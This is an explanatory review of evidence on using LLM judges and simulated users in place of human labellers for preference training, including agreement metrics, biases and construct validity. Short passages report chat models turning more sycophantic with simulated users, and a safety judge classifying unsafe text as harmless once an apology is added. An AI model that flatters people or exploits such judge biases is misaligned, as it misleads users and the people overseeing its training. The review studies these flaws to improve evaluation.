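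Comparisons of AI and human labels as training data don't establish that a method needing a tenth as many AI labels as another would also need a tenth as many human ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), for example, compared training on labels from an off-the-shelf language model with training on people's labels. Lambert writes that synthetic preference data performs comparably to human data in academic work, though leading laboratories still treat human data as a competitive advantage.

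### Simulated users in 2026

The largest recent comparison replaced people only as users and judges. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied four chat model setups. The first was an unmodified 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The second was the same model fine-tuned on ratings pooled from people in many countries, and the third was fine-tuned on the same ratings with an adjustment for each person. The fourth used either the Llama model or a larger one, with a description of the user in the prompt.

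The researchers invited back 530 of the people who had given those ratings two years earlier. Each participant talked to all four models side by side, without knowing which was which, and then ranked them. The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant from that person's profile. In one version it ranked transcripts of the participant's real conversations, and in the other it held the conversations itself.

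GPT-4o's estimates of the four models' strengths correlated with the human estimates at 0.99 when it read the real transcripts and at 0.98 when it held its own conversations. Both people and GPT-4o ranked the two fine-tuned models highest, the unchanged model third and the prompted model last. But GPT-4o reversed the top two when it judged the real transcripts. People had slightly preferred the individually adjusted model to the one trained on pooled ratings, though their rankings did not reliably separate the two. A developer would most need a precise judge for this comparison, since the other gaps were large.

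GPT-4o was much worse at predicting individuals. It picked the participant's favorite model 40 percent of the time from the transcripts and 32 percent of the time after its own conversations; guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. By comparison, participants' ratings and rankings agreed on the favorite 69 percent of the time.

Many of these errors cancelled out, so the overall results could still be right. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, for example, it ranked the first model it was shown as the best 45 percent of the time and the last one only 7 percent. The researchers had shuffled the order, so this bias helped each model about equally often. With a fixed order, it could have determined the ranking. A bias tied to the models' behavior, such as a preference for longer responses, doesn't cancel out this way. As in AlpacaFarm, people and the simulator both had that preference,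 and the fine-tuned models wrote longer responses.

The simulated conversations also differed from the real ones. GPT-4o tended to raise familiar policy debates, such as universal basic income, while people brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. Another language model rated how sycophantic the users were, meaning how readily they flattered and agreed, on a scale of 1 to 10. People averaged 1.2 and simulated users averaged 3.4. The chat models responded by being more sycophantic and more opinionated with simulated users than with people.

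This matters for any experiment in which the simulator writes prompts as well as labels. Most simulated studies of label savings avoid the problem by using a fixed set of prompts. Studies of methods meant to learn from whole conversations can't do this, because what the user writes next depends on what the model has just written.

Kirk and colleagues describe their simulator as common but fairly simple, so more elaborate simulators might do better. Both fine-tuned models had learned from real people's ratings, so the experiment also doesn't test simulated training labels.

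### Smaller comparisons of win rates

Other recent studies suggest that effects found with simulated judges often appear with people too, but differ in size. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than a million synthetic preferences so that it could adapt to a new user from a few labelled examples. It beat a model without personalization 87 percent of the time with synthetic users and 70 percent of the time with people, so its lead over an even split fell from 37 points to 20. Part of that drop may come from the tasks, since the synthetic figure is an average over three tasks and the human figure covers only open-ended question answering.

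*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) also tested personalization on real users after learning from synthetic data. Each of 28 volunteers compared 15 pairs of answers to reveal their preferences, then judged personalized answers against GPT-4o's original ones. The personalized answers won 67 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 57 to 77 percent. This is good evidence that the method works for people, but the interval is too wide to be of much use for estimating how many labels the method saves.

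The gap between LLM judges and people can also depend on how researchers count ties. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) used LLM judges and non-expert annotators to compare a trained model with its starting model in a small blind test. By majority verdict, the trained model won 63 percent of pairs with the LLM judges and 51 percent with people. But people called about 41 percent of the pairs ties, compared with 23 percent for the LLM judges, and the trained model lost less often with people. The gap in wins alone therefore doesn't show that the LLM judges exaggerated the improvement. If we count each tie as half a win, the win rates are 75 percent with the LLM judges and 71 percent with people. If we leave ties out, people favored the trained model slightly more than the LLM judges did, by 85 percent to 83.

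A study that forces judges to choose can't show this difference. The difference could still affect training, because people who would have called a pair a tie must then pick a winner more or less at random.

### The untested claim

None of these experiments measures label savings with people, which would take at least two methods and several label counts.

| Study | Training methods with human labels | Numbers of human labels tried |
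|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | One | One for robotics, one for Atari |
| Ibarz and colleagues | One | Two: 3,400 and 6,800 |
| Dubois and colleagues | Four | One: 10,000 |
| Kirk and colleagues | Two | One existing dataset |

No published study of active selection in online RLHF appears to have had people label both actively and randomly selected pairs of a language model's responses. Oh and colleagues used only models as labellers. The closest experiment with people, by Zhou and Biyik, used simulated control tasks instead of language.

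Researchers can run some of these experiments with labels that people have already given, as *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* did. Existing labels aren't enough for online training, because the model keeps generating responses that nobody has labelled. *ActiveDPO* (2025) started with two datasets of human choices, but to avoid the cost of annotating new responses at every step, the researchers trained a reward model on those choices and used it to label the new responses.

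Smaller studies of preference learning show how a direct test could work. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) assigned 30 people to ordinary supervised labelling and 31 others to active learning in a content recommendation task. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) also used separate groups of about 40 people to test different ways of choosing questions. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), 36 participants played mushroom foragers and answered questions under the same six reward functions used in simulation. Giving people a known goal makes the human and simulated results directly comparable, but it removes the disagreements about goals that caused trouble in Atari.

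A full test with people would not be very expensive. To repeat Singhal and colleagues' comparison, for example, people would have to provide 45,000 labels, 38,400 for online DPO and 6,600 for AERO. Those labels would cost about $13,500 at the price the AlpacaFarm researchers paid, or at least $45,000 at Lambert's estimate for 2026.

Scheduling would be harder, because people would have to keep labelling throughout training. Ibarz and colleagues managed this for about 40 rounds per game, with clips that took seconds to judge. A language-model experiment with that many rounds would need about 1,000 labels per method in each round for the larger run and 165 for the smaller one.

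## What does agreement between an LLM judge and people prove?

Since nobody has measured label savings with people, researchers usually defend a simulator by showing that its choices agree with people's. This requires only a set of pairs that people have already labelled. But two simulators can agree with people equally often and still produce very different estimates of how many labels a method needs.

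### Three measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of pairs on which the simulator and a person choose the same response. Two people flipping coins would agree half the time, so 65 percent is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement. P_e is the agreement expected if the judge and the person chose independently, with each still picking each option as often as they do overall. If both choose the first response half the time, P_e is 0.5, and 65 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.15/0.5, or 0.30. Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On a common scale, values from 0.21 to 0.40 count as "fair".

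The same agreement rate can mean less when one response usually wins. Suppose each pair contains one response from a strong model and one from a weak model, and both the simulator and people choose the strong model's response 80 percent of the time. They would then agree by chance on 68 percent of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²), so 65 percent agreement gives a kappa of −0.09, slightly worse than chance.

The third measure is the correlation between two rankings of systems, such as the 0.98 in AlpacaFarm. Each system's win rate averages over many pairs, so a simulator can misjudge many individual pairs and still put the systems in the right order.

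### Two simulators with the same agreement

Suppose people have settled preferences and prefer the longer response in 65 percent of pairs. A random simulator picks the response they prefer with 65 percent probability and the other response otherwise. A length simulator always picks the longer response. Both agree with people on 65 percent of pairs, and if the order of the responses is random, both have a kappa of 0.30.

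The difference appears when a researcher collects several labels on each pair and takes the majority:

| Labels per pair | Majority matches people, random simulator | Majority matches people, length simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 72% | 65% |
| 11 | 85% | 65% |
| 101 | 99.9% | 65% |

A reward model benefits in much the same way from labels on many similar pairs. It can learn what people prefer from enough of the random simulator's labels, but when trained on the length simulator's labels it learns to score length, and after a million of them it still matches people on only 65 percent of pairs.

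The two simulators therefore bias estimates of sample efficiency in opposite directions. The random simulator overstates how many labels a method needs, since even 11 of its labels pick the better answer in a pair less reliably than one human label. The length simulator understates the number, because length is easy to learn. If it also scores the finished model, the win rate will climb towards 100 percent after few labels. A study of label savings would then measure how quickly each method learns to favor longer answers.

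Rankings of systems may not reveal the difference between the two simulators either. Like flipped labels, the random simulator's errors pull every win rate toward 50 percent. Win rates of 60 and 70 percent become 53 and 56 percent. The order stays the same, but the gap is multiplied by the kappa of 0.30, falling from ten points to three. The length simulator also ranks systems correctly as long as better systems write longer responses, as they did in AlpacaFarm.

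Asking each simulator the same question twice would tell these two apart. The random simulator would repeat its answer about 55 percent of the time, and the length simulator always would. Real errors are harder to classify, because a judge can make the same mistake on a pair every time without following any pattern across pairs. Such mistakes largely cancel out over many pairs. The harmful errors are those that correlate with something a reward model can learn, such as length, and neither percent agreement nor kappa measures that correlation.

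### Where the 80 percent figure comes from

The claim that LLM judges agree with people as often as people agree with one another comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Six chat models answered 80 two-part questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time, and a changed verdict counted as a tie.

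On answers to the first part, GPT-4 agreed with a person on 85 percent of the votes without ties, while two people agreed on 81 percent. With ties included, the figures were 66 and 63 percent. Chance agreement is about 50 percent without ties and 33 percent with them, which puts GPT-4's kappa at roughly 0.70 and 0.49.

Leaving out ties removed 36 percent of the votes, probably including many of the closest comparisons. It also made the weaker judges look closer to GPT-4. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models, GPT-4 agreed with people on 87 percent of votes without ties, Claude on 84 percent and GPT-3.5 on 83 percent. With ties included, GPT-4 scored 64 percent and the other two 53 and 54 percent. Those two reached a clear verdict less often, partly because their verdicts changed with the order of the answers, and the figures without ties left those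 cases out.

Agreement also depended on how much the models GPT-4 was comparing differed in quality, rising from about 70 percent for similar models to nearly 100 percent for very different ones. Two versions of a training method usually produce models of similar quality, so the lower figure is the relevant one for most human-feedback experiments.

Some of the disagreement was tentative. When a labeller's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the labeller GPT-4's explanation. Labellers found it reasonable in 75 percent of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34 percent.

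### Easy comparisons

An LLM judge can look good overall and still be poor at choosing between responses to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used GPT-5 to score four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores had a 0.47 correlation with reference scores. But picking the response GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt gave only 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

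Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts. Some prompts drew poor responses from every model, and GPT-5 scored them all low. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. RLHF labels always compare responses to the same prompt, so the higher correlation is weak evidence that GPT-5 would agree with people on those labels.

The scoring scale was part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two responses to the same prompt tied about two thirds of the time. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 to compare the two responses directly, instead of scoring each one, raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21 to 61 percent. However, direct comparison did worse than scoring in a stricter test with four responses per prompt and a limited budget.

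Landesberg then added a deliberately bad response to each prompt. The correlation rose to 0.82, and agreement on which of two responses was better rose from 68 to 88 percent, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the original four responses apart. The reference scores came with the data and are only a proxy for quality. The experiment therefore shows how the choice of test pairs can inflate agreement, but it doesn't measure how well GPT-5 matches people.

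The choice of pairs matters especially for active selection. If a method favors close pairs, most of its labels will be for the pairs the simulator labels least reliably. Agreement measured on randomly drawn pairs will then overstate how closely the labels in the experiment match people's.

### Consistent judges that disagree with people

Random error can't explain every gap between LLM judges and people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people and two small LLM judges scored 300 responses from GPT-2, an early and weak language model. The people agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.97 between pairs. Each LLM judge scored every response three times. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97 percent of responses, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92 percent, but their correlations with the average human score were only 0.28 and 0.34.

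The two judges also had a correlation of 0.53 with each other. If the qualities that people cared about were all they had in common, the correlation would be about 0.09 (0.28 × 0.34), so they probably share many of their errors. A reward model trained on either judge could learn those errors. Adjusting for length barely changed the correlations, so length was not the cause, and a researcher who had checked only for length bias would have missed the problem.

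Stronger judges showed a similar pattern on a harder task, though the evidence is less clear. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 assess freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three LLM judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) rated how thoroughly GPT-5.4 had covered each step of the legal reasoning. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the students. The judges' correlations with the students' average rating ranged from 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are consistent with a pattern that models share, not with human judgment.

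Most of the students' ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, and the students were within one point of each other 87 percent of the time. When nearly all ratings are alike, chance agreement is high, so the alpha of 0.09 doesn't mean that the students rated at random. On the simpler question of whether a step was present, they agreed 97 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.14, which implies that they would have agreed about 96.5 percent of the time by chance. The narrow range of ratings also limits how well any judge could correlate with the students, because the students themselves disagreed on the differences that remained.

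The students and the judges ranked GPT-5.4's three prompts in the same order. A developer choosing among those prompts would have made the same choice with either group, but could not have relied on the judges to reproduce the students' ratings of individual answers.

### Does the judge do as well as another person?

No fixed level of agreement is good enough for every task, because people agree more on some tasks than on others. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) therefore asks whether an LLM represents a group of people at least as well as a member of the group does. At least three people label 50 to 100 items, and the test sets aside one person at a time. On each item, it compares how well that person and the LLM each agree with the remaining people.

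Suppose that the LLM does at least as well as the person on 80 percent of items, and the person does at least as well as the LLM on 85 percent. (Ties count for both.) The LLM is 5 points behind. Because its labels are cheaper, the test gives it an allowance of 10 points if the people are crowdworkers and 20 if they are experts. The LLM counts as beating a person if its deficit is significantly smaller than the allowance, and it passes the test if it beats at least half the people.

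Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one LLM passed with some form of prompt. The exception was a set of comparisons from MT-Bench, the benchmark that had made LLM judges popular, and the only dataset in which people chose between chatbots' responses. This result doesn't prove that the judges were worse than people, because the dataset had only three experts and 120 items, and GPT-4o matched the majority 68 percent of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 66 percent of the time. But the test did not support replacing people on the task that most resembles labelling for RLHF.

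The original test needs the same people to label all the items, which is rare in preference datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws several human labels for each item, replaces one with the LLM's label, and checks how much agreement falls. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by up to a tenth, so an alpha of 0.40 may fall to 0.34. Across 18 LLMs and 20 datasets, 35 percent of judge-dataset pairs passed with a standard prompt, and 47 percent passed with the best prompt for each judge.

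Passing either test is better evidence than a high agreement percentage, but both tests reward consistency, which a simulator should not always have. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for choices between categories, a judge that always predicts the majority vote gets a perfect score on their measure for comparing judges. That suits a researcher who wants one good label per item, but a simulator also needs to reproduce people's inconsistency, which the single GPT-4 prompt in AlpacaFarm did not do. A judge could also pass either test even if most of its errors favored longer answers.

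### Why results differ by task

Judges tend to match people best when there is something close to a right answer. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 LLMs and three experts grade 1,994 answers against reference answers. The average kappa between two experts was 0.80, and 27 of the LLMs agreed with the experts about that well or better. Calderon and colleagues report lower agreement among people, 0.49 on a similar statistic, for the MT-Bench comparisons, most of which have no reference answer. A judge's success at grading against reference answers is therefore weak evidence that it can stand in for people on comparisons like MT-Bench's.

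Han and colleagues also show why correlation can mislead in grading. They describe a judge that scores every answer about 0.3 too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with people might be 0.95, but its kappa would be only 0.45. A constant error like this cancels out when a judge compares two responses.

Results also vary within a single task. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, all the LLMs passed the test on questions about the color of skin lesions in images but struggled with questions about their shape. In Tiwari's experiment, Qwen's correlation with people was 0.68 on factual questions, 0.51 on mathematics and only 0.13 on writing. Llama's was nearly as high as Qwen's on factual questions but only 0.03 on mathematics. An average over many kinds of prompt can therefore hide a kind on which the judge is of little use.

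An LLM judge's accuracy also depends on the prompt. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 could accept a wrong answer to a mathematics problem it could solve, because the answers it was grading misled it. With the ordinary prompt, it failed in 14 of 20 trials. When the researchers had it solve the problem first and then included its solution in the grading prompt, it failed in 3.

### Position and length

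To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues generated two similar answers to each question with GPT-3.5 and had LLM judges compare them in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65 percent of the pairs, favored whichever answer came first for 30 percent, and favored whichever came second for 5 percent. Claude-v1 favored the first answer for 75 percent. The test was hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart.

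Randomizing the order, as Kirk and colleagues did, turns position bias into noise but leaves length bias in place. To measure length bias, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers that contained lists by adding a reworded copy of each answer's list, which added no information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 cases, and GPT-4 did in two. All three models are long out of date, so these numbers can't be applied to current judges, but the test is easy to repeat.

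People like longer answers too, so the bias that matters is the difference between how length affects the judge's scores and how it affects theirs. This difference can go in either direction. In Tiwari's experiment, people's scores rose slightly with length (a correlation of 0.16), while Qwen's fell slightly (−0.11). Penalizing long answers would have moved Qwen's scores further from people's.

### How well do reward models predict people's choices?

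A reward model trained on a dataset usually predicts that dataset's labels better than a prompted LLM does. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on the UltraFeedback dataset, using the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model for both. Without training on UltraFeedback, the model matched 52 percent of the labels when it answered immediately and 68 percent when it reasoned first. Reward models built from it and trained on UltraFeedback matched 73 to 74 percent. But GPT-4 supplied the labels, so these figures measure agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people.

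The trained models also had the advantage of being tested on the kind of data they were trained on. Mahan and colleagues developed a third approach, which trains an LLM to judge in words. On unfamiliar tasks, it beat conventional reward models by 10 to 45 percent but untrained LLM judges by only 2 to 6 percent. This suggests that the untrained judges did better on those tasks than the conventional reward models. The result is relevant to choosing a simulator because reinforcement learning also produces unfamiliar responses.

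The best-documented figures for gold models come from testing them against people's choices. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a common set-up for summarization, a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. The model correctly predicted 73.6 percent of held-out choices, which is a kappa of about 0.47 if the choices were balanced. That is close to the 75 percent for DeepMind's 2024 simulator and the 79 percent for the gold model that Raychev and colleagues trained on Reddit votes.

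The labels in such an experiment can match people less often than the gold model's accuracy suggests. Zhou and colleagues sampled each label from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, as in the DeepMind study. If the gold model gave its preferred response a 73.6 percent chance on every pair, and people also chose that response 73.6 percent of the time, a simulated label would match a person's label 61 percent of the time (0.736² + 0.264²).

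In that case, though, the gold model would be perfect. It would give the exact probability of people choosing each response, and nothing could predict their individual choices better. If people instead had settled preferences, the same 73.6 percent would mean that the gold model was wrong on about a quarter of the pairs, and its errors might all favor the same kind of response. One human label per pair isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because the accuracy is the same in both.

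## When does a reward model count as a measure of human preference?

To interpret a gold model's accuracy, a researcher has to specify what the scores should measure and then look for evidence beyond that accuracy. Psychologists have long faced the same problem with tests of intelligence and anxiety, which, like preference, nobody can observe directly. They use the term "construct validity" for how far evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of what it is named after.

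### What a valid score should predict

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, wrote for psychologists who had no fully trustworthy standard to check a test against. They argued that a construct such as anxiety gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the laws that connect it to other constructs and to observable things. A test gains support when its scores match the network's predictions. In their example, scores on a test of anxiety correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam, and at 0.45 with how tense their fraternity brothers think they are. The scores hardly correlate with social class or career aims, which makes it unlikely that the test measures academic ambition instead.

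If a reward model measures human preference, its scores should predict people's choices. People should choose the higher-scoring response more often when the gap in scores is larger. If someone inserts a factual error into a good answer, its score should fall about as much as people's approval does. The scores should also predict choices between responses from a model trained to maximize them, not just between ordinary responses. An agreement rate on a fixed set of response pairs tests only part of this.

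A failed prediction alone isn't enough to identify what went wrong. If a reward model and people disagree about flattering answers, the model may be wrong, the people may have read the answers carelessly, or the researcher may have misunderstood what people wanted.

### Agreement for the wrong reason

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, ask for two kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait, and discriminant evidence is a weak correlation between measures of traits that should differ. Researchers need both because a score reflects the method as well as the trait. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another's character and took a word-association test. Their ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the two measures of courtesy correlated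 at only 0.13.

The same thing could happen with a simulator. Suppose people and an LLM judge both rate a set of answers for helpfulness and for confidence. The judge's helpfulness ratings correlate at 0.45 with people's helpfulness ratings but at 0.80 with its own confidence ratings, while people's two sets of ratings correlate at only 0.30. The judge's helpfulness ratings then largely measure confidence, and a researcher who checked only their agreement with people's ratings would not notice. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes real cases. LLM judges often conflate fluency with relevance, and adding an apology to an unsafe text can lead a safety judge to classify it as harmless.

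Cronbach and Meehl show how to calculate the minimum share of a test's reliable variation that comes from something the test isn't meant to measure. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and scores on a creativity test correlate at 0.40 with scores on an arithmetic knowledge test. Then at least 0.40², or 16 percent, of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is unrelated to creativity. The same calculation applies to a reward model whose scores correlate at 0.40 with length on responses where length doesn't affect people's preferences.

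When people do care about such a quality, the simulator's preferences should have the same correlation with it as people's own choices. To measure this for flattery, a researcher could add a compliment to some answers and compare how far the simulator's and people's preferences shift.

Campbell and Fiske distinguish reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods, from validity, which is agreement between very different ones. Two reward models that share a base model and training labels are very similar methods, so their agreement is evidence of reliability but only weak evidence that either measures preference.

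### Valid for what?

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argues that validity is a property of the meaning and use of scores, not of the test itself. Further evidence is needed to establish whether scores have the same meaning for other people or in other settings. In *DualEval* (2026), a publicly available reward model picked the human winner in 57 percent of coding comparisons and 71 percent of mathematics comparisons, while a proprietary one did so in 74 and 88 percent. Both models agreed with people less often on coding, so a claim that either one measures human preference is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of prompt.

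Messick describes two ways a measure can go wrong. It can be too narrow and miss part of the construct, the quality it is meant to measure, as a simulator would if its scores reflected factual accuracy but not tone. It can also be too broad and respond to something irrelevant, as a simulator would if it gave padded answers higher scores. Many measures have both faults. What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant to a test of the broader ability that schools call mathematical power. A confident tone is irrelevant if the scores should measure accuracy, but relevant if they should measure what people like.

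Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, gives a procedure for checking whether scores support a conclusion. Researchers write out the argument that leads from the scores to their conclusion, including every assumption, and then look for evidence for each step. More ambitious conclusions need more support. To conclude from a simulation that method A beats method B, a researcher must assume that the simulator's errors don't favor A enough to change the order. To conclude that A needs a tenth as many labels as B, the researcher must also assume that replacing simulated labels with human ones would increase the number of labels both methods need by the same factor.

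A simulator can be valid for ranking methods but not for estimating how many human labels they need. Suppose that method A needs 5,000 simulated labels to reach a certain win rate and method B needs 50,000, but that with human labels A needs 20,000 and B needs 60,000. The simulator ranks the methods correctly, but it implies that A needs a tenth as many labels as B, when the real figure is a third. Kane argues that evidence for an interpretation doesn't validate a use built on it, and that rejecting a use doesn't necessarily refute the interpretation. AlpacaFarm's rank correlation of 0.98 therefore supports using its simulator to rank methods but not to count labels. Nor would a wrong estimate of label savings show that the simulator ranks methods badly.

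If people supply the training labels and a simulator only judges the finished models, the simulator's uniformly random mistakes are harmless for both uses. Two models that people like equally will still have equal simulated win rates, so the methods will match at the same label counts as they would without the mistakes, and the estimated savings in labels won't change.

### Correcting for unreliable ratings

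A low correlation between a simulator and people doesn't necessarily mean that the simulator is wrong, because people's ratings contain random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that is not random error. If two sets of scores have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, and their random errors are independent, the correlation between the underlying quantities is

r_underlying = r_observed / √(r₁ × r₂)

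Charles Spearman's 1904 correction for attenuation divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If a judge's scores correlate at 0.5 with people's ratings, and the reliabilities are 0.6 for the people and 0.95 for the judge, the denominator is √0.57, or 0.755, and the underlying correlation is 0.66. Even a judge that tracked people's stable opinions perfectly would show a correlation of only 0.755 with these ratings.

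Researchers can estimate the reliability of averaged ratings by splitting the raters at random into two halves and correlating the halves' averages. If that correlation is h, the reliability of the full average is 2h/(1 + h), so a correlation of 0.43 gives a reliability of 0.60. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses this method with repeated random splits to correct correlations with human ratings of language models' behavior. The study uses human ratings as its main standard because LLM judges may share biases with the models they rate.

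The corrected value depends heavily on the estimate of people's reliability. The table keeps the observed correlation at 0.5 and the judge's reliability at 0.95.

| Reliability of people's ratings | Implied underlying correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 0.40 | 0.81 |
| 0.30 | 0.94 |
| 0.25 | 1.03 |

The last value is impossible, so a researcher who got it would know that an estimate or assumption was wrong. The value of 0.94 is possible, but it would make a mediocre judge look excellent only because the human ratings were poor. The formula also treats shared errors as real agreement. If people who skim favor long answers they would reject if they read carefully, and the judge favors them too, the correction will exaggerate how well the judge measures people's considered opinions.

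Unreliable ratings don't explain every low correlation. In Tiwari's experiment, both the people and the LLM judges rated so consistently that correcting for unreliability would barely change the judges' low correlations with people.

### When reliability describes the answers, not the judge

To use the correction, a researcher also needs the judge's reliability. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that the usual statistics can easily mislead. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten claims, and each answer contained a random selection of them, with a similar but different statement in place of many of the missing ones. Zhu therefore knew the correct verdict on every claim in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which claims each answer contained. It returned usable verdicts on 180 answers and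 got 4.7 percent of the verdicts wrong.

Zhu also calculated KR-20, a standard measure of internal consistency that is high when answers that satisfy one item on a checklist tend to satisfy the others. It was 0.522 for Claude's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. A judge that made no errors would therefore have scored almost the same, and the low value mostly reflects how Zhu made the answers. In simulations with the error rate fixed at 4.7 percent, changing how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

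Errors can make a judge look more consistent. If Claude's mistakes had been independent, KR-20 would have averaged about 0.47, but they clustered by question and within answers, which raised it back up to 0.52. Claude's KR-20 therefore matches a flawless judge's partly by coincidence.

Two other statistics were also low for a flawless judge. The dependability index, which depends on how far scores lie from a pass mark, was between 0.54 and 0.68 for the correct verdicts. A reader could easily mistake it for the chance of a correct pass-or-fail decision. Livingston–Lewis accuracy was between 0.75 and 0.85. It treats the ten checklist items as a sample from a larger set, so it counts chance differences in which items made the list as error.

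Zhu explains that researchers can't isolate the judge's own contribution when they use one judge with one prompt, because neither varies. Repeating the prompt measures only the randomness in how the model generates text. To learn about the judge, researchers need correct labels or several wordings of the instructions. In this experiment, comparison with the correct labels showed that Claude accepted 10.4 percent of the claims that were absent and rejected 0.1 percent of those that were present. A developer who used Claude to decide which answers pass would let too many through, and none of the three statistics would show this.

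The correction for attenuation also depends on the answers used. Reliability is higher when answers vary widely in quality, so a researcher who measures it on such answers and then uses it to correct a correlation on pairs of answers that are close in quality will correct too little.

### Do people and judges find the same cases difficult?

An LLM judge might agree fairly well with people about quality but struggle with different cases than they do. Cong, Hahn and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), using SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries. Eight people had rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The researchers had 17 open-weight language models with up to 14 billion parameters rate the same summaries.

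They then fitted a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, to each group's ratings. If P(c) is the chance that a rater gives a summary c points, the model assumes that

ln(P(c + 1) / P(c)) = quality − severity − dimension − threshold

Severity is how strict the rater is, dimension is how hard it is to score well on that dimension, and threshold is how hard it is to move from c points to c + 1. Like the Bradley–Terry model, this model turns differences on a single scale into probabilities. It also gives an expected value for every rating. Cong and colleagues measured how difficult a summary was to judge on one dimension by the average distance between its actual and expected ratings.

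The two groups' estimates of quality had a correlation of 0.37, but their measures of difficulty had a correlation of only 0.15. When the researchers compared only the better raters (the three human experts and the seven largest language models), the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was 0.09 for difficulty.

The mismatch went in opposite directions for consistency with the article and for coherence. Cong and colleagues called a case hard if its difficulty was above the median for that group of raters. For consistency, 75 percent of cases were hard for the language models and 51 percent for people. For coherence, 35 percent were hard for the models and 57 percent for people.

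Attenuation may also have lowered these correlations, because each human difficulty score averages the ratings of only eight people, or three in the comparison with experts, and so contains a lot of random error. But attenuation alone would not explain why consistency was harder for models and coherence was harder for people.

The result conflicts with *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, where the texts that language models disagreed about tended to be the ones that people disagreed about too. In that study the task was to sort texts into categories, which may explain the difference. If the pattern in summaries also holds for comparisons, a method that picks pairs on which models disagree would send people many factual questions that are easy for them. A simulator would overstate how hard those questions are for people and understate how hard questions of coherence are.

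### Are people's labels a sound standard?

All these checks treat people's judgments as the standard. Chehbouni and colleagues object that early studies of LLM judges mainly showed a correlation with human judgments, which may not be valid themselves. In SummEval, one of their examples, human raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Later studies gave LLM judges different definitions of fluency or none, used scales ranging from 1–3 to 1–100, and had the judges score summaries one at a time or in pairs. A correlation between scores from such different procedures is hard to interpret, even if both sets are labeled "fluency".

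Cronbach and Meehl had already warned that the standard used to check a test may be no more valid than the test. They also described how people can come to trust a test more than its standard. People first judged temperature by touch, and early thermometers were credible because they roughly agreed with touch. But thermometers gave more regular results, different observers read them the same way, and physicists eventually explained why they worked, so we now trust a thermometer over touch when the two disagree.

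We would need that kind of evidence about an LLM judge before attributing its disagreements with people to human error. Consistency alone is not enough. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that even replicable results are uninformative without valid measures. Results from a fixed simulator are very easy to replicate.

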